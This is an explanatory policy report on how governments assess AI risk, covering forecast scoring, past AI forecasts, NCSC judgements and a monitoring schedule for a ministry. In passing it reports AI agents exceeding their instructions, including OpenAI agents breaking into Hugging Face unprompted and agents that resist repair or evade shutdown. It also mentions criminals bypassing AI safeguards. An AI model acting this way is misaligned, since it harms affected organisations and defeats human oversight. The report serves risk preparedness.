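Suppose many hospitals use AI agents from the same supplier to manage appointments and prescriptions. After a software update, the agents misinterpret an instruction and start changing patients' records. Nobody has attacked the hospitals, so this isn't a cyber attack in the usual sense. The emergency is also too sudden for the Chronic Risks Analysis, which is meant to cover slow changes.

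The guide to the 2026 register describes no risk of this kind. The closest is the new "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government puts the likelihood of such an outage at 1 to over 25 per cent and its impact at moderate to catastrophic. These ranges cover nine of the 25 boxes in the matrix, so they give planners little idea of how much to prepare.

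The government could reply that a separate entry is unnecessary. It prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of essential services, instead of trying to list every possible disaster. Several witnesses had recommended this approach to the Lords committee. It makes sense for a hospital, which needs paper records and extra staff whether its computers fail because of an attack, a bad update or an AI agent's mistake.

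The argument is weaker for stopping the incident. In an ordinary outage, computers stop working and engineers restart them. A malfunctioning agent may keep working, copy its mistakes into other systems and interfere with attempts to repair them. Someone has to find every copy of the agent and decide whether to switch them all off, even where hospitals depend on them, and an outage plan wouldn't cover that decision.

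The government seems to agree that such incidents need their own plans. On 12 October 2026, three months after the new register, Narayan, the minister for AI, warned Parliament of a growing risk of serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Narayan announced that the government was taking its "first steps" towards a plan for responding when agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that an incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

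Work on cyber defence was much further along. Two pilot programmes had already used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, and Narayan extended the work. This lead may have little to do with the order in which risks entered the register, because officials have dealt with hackers for decades and with AI agents for only a few years. Still, a risk with its own entry has an owner who must estimate its likelihood and impact. Three organisations, including the NCSC, are helping to plan for incidents with AI agents, and it is less clear who would own that risk.

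The government keeps some highly sensitive risks out of the public register, so the classified assessment may already include an AI failure that no attacker caused. That would help ministers and officials, but not a hospital or water company that relies on the public version. The hospital example doesn't seem sensitive enough to justify leaving it out.

If the government adds an entry, it will have to choose an assessment period. A risk with no attacker would count as non-malicious and be assessed over five years. But AI agents can change at least as quickly as terrorist groups, so the government's reason for using two years also applies to them. The government could avoid the choice by asking the same experts about both periods. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be even harder to classify. For Hugging Face it was a cyber attack, but no person had ordered it, so officials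 would struggle to score the attacker's "intent".

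## How well forecasts at each range have held up

AI forecasts looking about a year ahead have mostly been fairly close, while many that looked further ahead expected too little progress. This record can help a planner decide how far to trust two-year and five-year estimates of an AI risk. But nearly all of the evidence concerns what AI can do, because few forecasts of harm have reached the dates they were made for.

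### How to score a probability

A forecast of 80 per cent is neither right nor wrong by itself, so it needs a grade. The Brier score is the squared error, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80 per cent forecast scores:

(1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens

(0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

A forecaster's record is their average Brier score over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who knows nothing about the questions can score 0.25 by answering 50 per cent every time, so a forecaster with a higher average has done worse than that.

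A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 20 per cent likely happen about a fifth of the time, but calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose three out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave all ten a 30 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A second forecaster gave 75 per cent to four events, including the three that happened, and zero to the other six. They are also perfectly calibrated but score 0.075, and only their forecasts help people decide which events to prepare for.

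The same idea applies to ranges. If someone gives many 80 per cent ranges, about four in five should contain the true value.

### Why a forecast for 2050 has no record

Suppose one expert gives a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and another gives 20 per cent. Unless the catastrophe happens sooner, nobody can score either forecast for over 23 years, and the scores won't help much even then. If there is no catastrophe, the experts will get Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.04. But the first expert gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second gave it 80 per cent, so a reader who had trusted both equally should then be only 53 per cent confident in the first expert's figure.

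It would take about 50 independent events to tell with reasonable confidence whether events an expert calls 10 per cent likely happen 10 or 20 per cent of the time. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way, because no one will observe 50 separate chances of a catastrophe while the forecast is still useful.

Experts' long-range forecasts are usually judged by their record on nearer questions. This works only if skill at short range carries over to long range, and the evidence for that is weak. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked superforecasters and subject experts about the next few years and about disasters by 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. When the institute scored the first short-range questions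 in 2025, it found no clear relationship between people's accuracy and how much they worried about the long run, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either figure.

### Distance and subject

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He went on to compare such experts' forecasts with what happened. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years.

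The forecasts covered two things that change slowly, national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead. How quickly accuracy falls therefore depends on the subject. A country usually needs years and large facilities to build a bomb, whereas a state can break up within months, as the Soviet Union did in 1991.

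Some drivers of AI progress are easier to forecast than others. Data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, and trends in computing power have some predictive value, according to the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues. But a company can develop a better training method without any outward sign, and that method may change what AI can do within months.

The tournament's early results fit the less predictable pattern. Four of its questions concerned AI's performance on tests two to three years ahead. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent chance to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6 per cent. One question asked whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The experts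 did better than the superforecasters, but both groups had poor Brier scores on the Olympiad question, at 0.84 for experts and 0.95 for superforecasters, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The record at one year is much better. The research group Epoch AI compared a survey's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40 per cent, and the actual best was 40.7. The median was also about right on a test of AI research skills. It was too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. The largest miss was on the hacking test Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Cybench is probably the test most relevant to near-term risk.

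Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's predictions against a year and a half of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

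Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so some of his forecasts are formal and include ranges. The table shows some of the forecasts he checked.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32 per cent | 40 per cent by the end of 2025, 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23 per cent | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
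| Length of task AI completes with 80 per cent success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4 per cent | 5.7 per cent |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On FrontierMath, Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but his forecast was still 62 points too low with more than three months to go. He had expected a score of 97 per cent in 2030, so his timing was off by more than three years.

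The length of the time horizon can't fully explain this error. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI checked expected 40 per cent by the end of 2025, more than Todd forecast for a year later. They may have followed AI more closely, or started from a more recent score. A commissioner who sees a bad two-year forecast should look at who made it and what baseline they used before attributing the error to the time horizon.

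Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster after 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20.

The second mistake makes long forecasts look especially bad. Suppose a score of 5 per cent doubles every six months, but a forecaster expects it to double every year. After six months the forecast is 7 per cent and the true score is 10, a gap of 3 points. After two years the forecast is 20 per cent and the true score is 80, a gap of 60 points. Both gaps come from the same mistake about the speed of progress.

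The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, about 28 years early, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, a forecast that will score 0.86 if the solution holds up.

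Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI developers by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The economic result matters as much for risk assessment as the test scores, because it shows that AI can become far more capable than forecasters expected without its effects on society also arriving early.

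Some forecasters also predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its numbers with the first year of events and found progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July they had raised the figure to about 75 per cent. The result also depends on the averaging method, since counting every prediction equally in the original grading gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The scenario nevertheless underestimated AI revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

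Todd's scorecard also contains fewer independent tests than it seems to. Mathematics and programming scores, the length of tasks AI can complete and company revenue all rose partly because the same trend sped up. If that trend had slowed instead, most of the forecasters who now look too cautious would have looked reckless at the same time. Eighteen months of correlated results are good evidence that forecasters misjudged this acceleration, but weaker evidence that they will always underestimate the pace of progress.

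Three of the five outcomes fell within Todd's ranges, and his forecasts for the other two were far too low. If these were 80 per cent ranges and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about 26 per cent of the time. The number of misses alone would then be weak evidence of poor calibration, but their size and direction suggest a real problem.

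### Checking the NCSC's judgements

In principle anyone can score the NCSC's graded judgements, but their wording often makes this difficult. In January 2024 the agency judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. When the 2025 edition of its assessment came out, the compliance company ISMS.online wrote that many of the agency's earlier predictions had come true, but the two years had not yet ended, and a prediction this broad was very unlikely to fail.

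Readers can also easily credit a judgement with evidence from the wrong period. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This counts towards the May 2025 edition, which looks to 2027, and not towards the 2024 judgement, because the two years it covered had ended in January.

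The table sets six judgements against the evidence available by early December 2026.

| Judgement | Edition and likelihood | Could it fail? | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | 2024, almost certain | Hardly, since any increase counts | The reported rise came after the period ended |
| More advanced uses of AI before 2025 | 2024, unlikely | Only with a definition of "advanced" | In May 2025 the NCSC still described attackers' use of AI for malware as basic |
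| AI improves existing methods of attack rather than creating new ones | 2025, highly likely | Yes | Correct so far |
| More kinds of attacker gain access to AI tools | 2025, highly likely | Yes | Correct |
| Skilled attackers use AI for both scale and evasion | 2025, highly likely | Yes | Clear for scale, doubtful for evasion |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | 2025, unlikely | Yes, although "advanced" is open to argument | Probably wrong |

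The 2025 edition made a fairly specific forecast that proved correct. The agency expected skilled criminals to bypass the safeguards on commercial AI tools for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and to offer the results to less skilled attackers. In November 2026 it reported that attackers were using AI frameworks originally designed for this kind of testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these frameworks, Artex. The attackers exploit old weaknesses, as the agency had also expected.

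Evasion is the exception. The NCSC says the new frameworks are easy to detect, although later ones may not be. The most skilled attackers may already have stealthier tools, which would be the hardest to count.

The date of the check can affect the verdict. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of 3 November, experts had seen many more software flaws come to light but no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements could be true because they are about different things, but someone grading the 2025 edition at the start of the month might have been much less impressed.

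The judgement about fully automated attacks, which the agency rated unlikely (25 to 35 per cent), is the most useful one to check.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds simulated computer networks to test whether AI models can break into them. The hardest, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised this network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed even AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network until April, and the speed of progress since then surprised the institute.

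AISI tested the models on a simulated network with their cyber safeguards switched off. But OpenAI's agents had already broken into a real company, Hugging Face, that summer, and no person had told them to. It is still debatable whether either case counts as an "advanced attack" in the NCSC's sense. If either does, a forecast of 30 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.49, which is poor but doesn't discredit the agency, since events with a 30 per cent chance should happen fairly often.

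The damage to the assessment as a whole is harder to score. The agency responded to the test with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). According to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, by the security firm fromIT, the agency now considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. By that standard, its own May 2025 assessment lasted about 19 months at most. An organisation that had used it to set a three-year security budget would have had to reopen the budget about halfway through.

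The agency's newer judgements extend to 2028, as does its successor assessment, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). In its annual report, published on 3 November, the agency judged it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. This judgement is a clear improvement because it specifies a kind of attack, a target and a date. At 85 per cent, the middle of the "highly likely" band, it will score 0.02 if it comes true and 0.72 if it doesn't. The judgement can be scored only if investigators can tell when malware is AI-powered and the agency says whether "by 2028" includes that year.

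### How the dates for highly capable AI moved

Forecasts of when AI will overtake human experts can't be scored yet, but their revisions can show how stable they are. The AI Futures Project updates its dates every few months. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

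The forecast dates hardly changed in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50 per cent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

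Less than three months later, the group revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's contribution. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. In August, their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 per cent chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

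If METR's estimate is right, a three-month forecast therefore failed badly. METR would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old one. The group's methods also give different dates for the superhuman researcher. Its main model, adjusted to match the speed-up, has a median of February 2027, while a projection based on how much AI helps staff with their work points to mid-2028. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and it has not yet worked out why its model was wrong.

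These dates have moved both later and earlier. The *AI 2027* scenario depicted the automation of AI research in 2027, and by the end of 2025 Kokotajlo's median for the earlier milestone of automated coding was late 2029. Now the group has returned to 2027. This reversal suggests large uncertainty more than a constant bias. Repeated moves in one direction would have suggested that forecasters could have improved by moving further each time.

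A revision like this matters for a five-year assessment made a year earlier, such as the MIT-led Delphi study, even if the new dates turn out to be wrong. Some of the experts who answered in autumn 2025 presumably expected AI able to replace top researchers to arrive near the end of the study's five years or later. If it may instead arrive in the second year, conditions for most of the period could differ from what those experts pictured, and a reader can't adjust the experts' figure without knowing what they assumed.

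Conditional forecasts are easier to keep up to date. The LEAP experts' median probabilities of a global catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08 per cent with slow AI progress and 1 per cent with rapid progress. If a ministry ignored moderate progress for simplicity and gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and slow progress 80 per cent, its overall figure would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.08, or 0.26 per cent. If the November update persuaded it to raise the 20 per cent to 60, the overall figure would be 0.63 per cent. The ministry could make this change in a minute without consulting the experts again, although their conditional estimates would also become outdated eventually.

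The ministry shouldn't simply adopt the AI Futures Project's dates. They come from a handful of people who expect fast progress, while the median LEAP expert's answers in spring 2026 implied only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Todd's scoring suggests that panels like LEAP have underestimated the pace of progress, and the AI Futures Project's grading of its own scenario suggests that the scenario overestimated it at first. A planner could reasonably treat the project's and LEAP's forecasts as the rough ends of a range.

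### A shorter view or a wider one?

Fast change seems to favour short horizons. One-year forecasts of test scores were mostly close, while forecasts made 16 months ahead could miss by 60 points. The NCSC's judgements to 2027 needed replacing before 2027 began. If assessors can't forecast reliably beyond next year, they might do better to drop longer forecasts and report more often on the period they can forecast.

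This is a good argument against detailed long-range predictions. There is little point in asking an expert for an AI model's exact score on a particular test in 2031. But an assessment can still usefully cover years that are hard to forecast accurately. A ministry considering the three-year safeguard needs some view of later years. Leaving them out amounts to forecasting that they contain no risk worth paying to prevent, which is usually a worse forecast than a wide range. Short-range forecasts can fail too, as the AI Futures Project found after three months.

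If AI milestones tend to arrive earlier than experts expect, as repeated underestimates suggest, some dangers that seem to lie beyond an assessment's horizon will fall within it. An assessment in December 2024 that relied on the AI researchers' median of 2054 could have looked 25 years ahead and still left out an achievement that was apparently less than two years away. A longer horizon would not have been enough, because the more serious mistake was to assume that the achievement could not come before the median date.

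Wider ranges are less useful. A range from 2027 to 2100 is almost certain to be right but doesn't help anyone make a decision. For single probabilities, being less sure often worsens the score only slightly. Suppose Todd had said 20 per cent instead of 7 for the Millennium problem. If the solution holds up, he would score 0.64 rather than 0.86. If it doesn't, and AI solves no other by the end of 2027, he would score 0.04 rather than 0.005. On average, 20 per cent scores better whenever the true chance is above 13.5 per cent.

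A panel should use its track record to decide how much to widen its ranges. If its 80 per cent ranges have contained the truth only 60 per cent of the time, and its errors follow a bell curve, it should make the ranges about one and a half times as wide. If nearly all the misses lie on one side, as Todd's did, it should first move the middle of the range and then check how much widening is still needed. Doing this properly would take dozens of resolved questions, which should cover more than one burst of progress.

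This correction can be overdone. Todd says that he had fixed his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate, so moving those to earlier dates would correct the same mistakes twice. Forecasts of economic effects didn't need the correction. An assessor should therefore apply it mainly to forecasts of what AI can do, and be more cautious about moving up the dates for changes that depend on how quickly people and institutions adopt it.

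Subject to those limits, underestimation is a stronger reason to look further ahead than fast change is to look less far ahead. It should also influence short assessments. Suppose a panel in December 2026 expects some dangerous capability around the start of 2033, with an 80 per cent range from 2030 to 2036. Widening that range by half, evenly on both sides, moves its early end to the middle of 2028, only 18 months away. Even a two-year assessment would then have to include a capability that the panel's best guess places six years away.

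## Joining short and long assessments in one schedule

A short assessment can't examine every danger that might arrive early, so its authors have to choose which signs to look for, and a longer exercise can help. Experts who have spent weeks thinking about a distant danger can name the events in the next few years that would most change their minds about it, and quarterly pulse checks can then follow those events. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such events with a group of people who disagreed strongly about AI.

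### Near-term questions that would change long-term views

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for eight weeks to debate whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were "concerned" experts and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. By the end, the median concerned participant put the chance at 20 per cent and the median sceptic at 0.12 per cent.

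The organisers and participants suggested about 250 events, mostly before 2030, that might change these estimates. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions to answer in about ten minutes, and wrote four more detailed questions that took about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

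They measured a question's expected effect by its "value of information". A question scores well if the event is reasonably likely and the answer would change the person's estimate of the risk a lot:

value = P(event) × D(risk if it happens, current risk) + P(no event) × D(risk if it doesn't, current risk)

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is zero if the new estimate, q, equals the old one, p, and grows as they move apart. The logarithms give changes in very small probabilities more weight than subtraction would. The organisers compared each value with the maximum, the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20 per cent and sees a 35 per cent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 28 per cent if that happened and lower it to 15.7 per cent if it didn't.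 For her, the question's value is about 2 per cent of the maximum.

A typical concerned participant's most informative question scored only about 5 per cent of the maximum, and a typical sceptic's about 10 per cent. The table shows how five of the events would affect the median risk estimates. Each figure is a separate median, so the two figures in a cell need not average to the group's overall estimate.

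| Event by 2030 | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6 / 32 per cent | 0.10 / 0.10 per cent |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5 per cent or more | 28 / 17 per cent | 1.00 / 0.02 per cent |
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25 / 23 per cent | 1.00 / 0.10 per cent |
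| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 20 / 24 per cent | 0.12 / 0.10 per cent |
| The US economy grows by 4 per cent a year on average | 25 / 25 per cent | 0.10 / 0.10 per cent |

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. That is reasonable, because they would probably have seen convincing new evidence. But it is little use for a watch list, because a ministry needs to know what that evidence would be.

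The question about an evaluator's findings did best at reducing disagreement, ranking first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Learning the answer would narrow a typical pair's gap of 23 percentage points by about one point on average. If an evaluator did find these abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned person would become much more worried and the sceptic only slightly more. If 2030 passed without such a finding, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. A watch list should therefore record when an expected danger fails to appear.

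An impressive milestone can be a poor warning sign. The mathematics question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this only a 10 per cent chance and the median sceptic 20 per cent, yet neither group expected such a solution to change their estimate of the risk much.

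### Why neither side moved much

Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them citing the growing policy response to AI risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the same persistent disagreement after four months of discussion in the institute's 2022 tournament, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

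In explaining the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues put more weight on beliefs that go beyond AI. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that extinction would require a long chain of failures. The concerned group thought that many things would have to go right in succession for humans to survive, and pointed out that many species died out after more intelligent ones arrived. Few events before 2030 could settle these differences.

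The groups also disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates of the probability of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 per cent, because a one-in-ten chance of a 1 per cent risk already amounts to 0.1 per cent. People with very low estimates must therefore think any event that would alarm them is unlikely.

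Scientists who work with their opponents seem to change their minds more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of the scholars surveyed said that beliefs had shifted, while 41 per cent said it was complicated. But scientists can often test their theories with an experiment, which isn't possible for claims about the year 2100.

A ministry shouldn't expect its long exercise to produce agreement, but it can still collect a list of warning signs from each side. It should treat the ranking of those signs with caution, because with only 22 participants, Rosenberg and colleagues could not reliably rank many of the questions against each other. People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned group often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them lowered their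 estimates during the study because of such policies.

### An invented example: one warning sign

Suppose the experts in a long exercise put the risk of an AI disaster at 10 per cent. They name a warning sign that they expect to see within two years in 60 per cent of the dangerous futures and 20 per cent of the safe ones. The table applies these figures to 1,000 possible futures.

| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
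|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No disaster | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

If the sign appears, the risk is 60/240, or 25 per cent. If it doesn't, the risk is 40/760, or about 5 per cent. Even after the sign appears, three futures in four are safe, because safe futures were much more common to begin with.

Weighted by how likely they are, the two results must average to the original 10 per cent: 0.24 × 25 + 0.76 × 5.3 = 10. This is a quick way to check an expert's answers. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 answers, about 2 per cent of the total, for being logically inconsistent. By their measure, the invented sign scores about 10 per cent of the maximum, as much as a typical sceptic's best question. Most real signs will probably be weaker.

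The fall from 10 to 5 per cent applies only after the full two years, so each quarterly check justifies only part of it. If the sign is equally likely to appear in any of the eight quarters, the risk is still 9.5 per cent after one quarter without the sign and 8.0 per cent after four. An analyst who applied the full two-year adjustment every quarter would put the risk at 0.7 per cent after a year and might cancel a precaution that was still justified.

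Two signs can also mislead when they are not independent. If a second sign has the same percentages as the first and is independent of it, seeing both raises the risk to 50 per cent. But if both come from the same test of the same AI model, the second adds almost no information and the risk stays near 25 per cent.

The sign is useful only if it could change a decision. If a precaution breaks even at a 15 per cent risk, it isn't worth buying at 10 per cent but is at 25, so the ministry should watch for the sign. If the precaution breaks even at 5 per cent, the ministry should buy it now, because the risk would be just above that level even if the sign didn't appear. *Improving judgments of existential risk* makes the same point about early-warning indicators, which help only if they are real precursors of the danger and suggest a way to respond.

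### A two-year schedule for a ministry

The schedule below combines one long exercise with six pulse checks, and its figures are illustrative. Staff time excludes the outside experts' time. Production time for the long exercise starts when the first round of answers ends.

| Month | Step | Staff time | Production time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score the ministry's past judgements | 10 days | 2 weeks |
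| 1 | List the decisions, possible responses and their lead times | 15 days | 2 weeks |
| 2–6 | Long exercise with 30 experts, looking ten years ahead | 250 days | 3 months |
| 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24 | Pulse check on eight warning signs | 10 days each | 2 weeks |
| With each pulse check | Review assumptions that have expired | 2 days each | 1 week |
| Any time after month 6 | Early revision, if a trigger requires one | 40 days | 5 weeks |
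| 24 | Score the judgements made since month 1 | 10 days | 2 weeks |

Without an early revision, this schedule takes 357 days of staff time, or about four-fifths of one full-time job over the two years. The work is spread unevenly, though, and the long exercise needs nearly three people for five months.

The ten-year horizon comes from the lead times on the ministry's list, so another ministry might need a longer or shorter one. In the long exercise, the experts give probabilities, discuss a few scenarios and propose warning signs. For each sign, they estimate how likely it is in the dangerous futures and in the safe ones. The ministry then picks eight signs that could change one of its listed decisions and would appear early enough for it to respond. It should include some signs proposed by the least worried experts.

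The team running the pulse checks should get this list as soon as the experts have finished, without waiting for the full report. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) announced the Forecasting Research Institute's report on 11 March 2024, more than nine months after the discussions ended. A ministry that waited that long for the list would have lost nine months of monitoring.

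The institute has also used a long exercise to set up an ongoing watch list. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) took the four most informative questions from another of the institute's studies, which involved 21 AI experts, and opened them to public forecasting. Visitors can forecast each event and its effect on the long-run risk.

In each pulse check, staff mark every sign as "seen", "not seen" or "can't tell". The same 12 of the 30 experts also answer the same four forecasting questions each time, much as the LEAP panel answers repeated questions.

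Some events should prompt an update before the next scheduled check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at which 22 experts discussed how often to update models of AI risk. They did not agree on a frequency, but generally thought that important new evidence should lead to an update regardless of the schedule. Updating only on a fixed schedule can leave an assessment out of date when AI is changing quickly and waste effort when little has changed.

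The first trigger in the next table comes from Sarma and colleagues, and the second and third are based on suggestions from the workshop. The last is an addition that uses the ministry's own forecasts.

| Trigger | Who confirms it | What the ministry revises |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without help | Technical adviser | Scenarios that assume slower progress |
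| Investigators document a new kind of AI-assisted attack | Head of security | Forecasts of cyber incidents |
| An assumption behind a spending decision fails | Owner of the assumption | Every judgement that depends on it |
| The median forecast of a serious incident doubles between checks | Head of assessment | That forecast, after asking the experts why it changed |

A trigger works only if someone notices the event, so every assumption also has an expiry date. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and how confident the assessors are in it. The ministry can add an owner and an expiry date. "No AI system can complete a month-long software project alone" might expire after six months, and "the number of trained inspectors will stay below 200" after 18 months. When the date comes, the owner must renew the assumption with fresh evidence, change it or withdraw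 it. If the owner does nothing, the assumption lapses, along with the judgements that depend on it.

Scoring comes first because the results can improve the long exercise. If the ministry's past forecasts of AI capabilities were consistently too cautious, the experts should know this before they make new ones. By month 24, staff will have 20 forecasts to score from the first five pulse checks, each about the following quarter. That is too few to judge calibration, but enough to find questions that were too vague to score.

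### How the schedule can fail

The pulse checks may drift towards whatever is easiest to measure. The usual sign is rising test scores that have never affected a decision. Scores also stop being informative as AI models approach the maximum. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, on which the best score rose from 43 per cent in 2020 to 86 per cent in 2023. Many models then scored in the high 80s, so the test was of little use for comparing them.

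Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early indicator of a sudden jump in capabilities, but AI companies hold most of the data and may not want to share it. The ministry should keep an indicator like this on the list and mark it "can't tell" until it has enough data to judge. If the ministry drops the indicator, readers may assume that there is nothing to worry about.

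Triggers can also go off without any effect. The ministry can spot this by recording the number of days between each trigger and the decision that follows. If the usual result is another meeting or a higher threshold, the trigger isn't working. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers but warn against treating them as trip wires that automatically change policy. AI has passed professional exams and other milestones, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could foresee.

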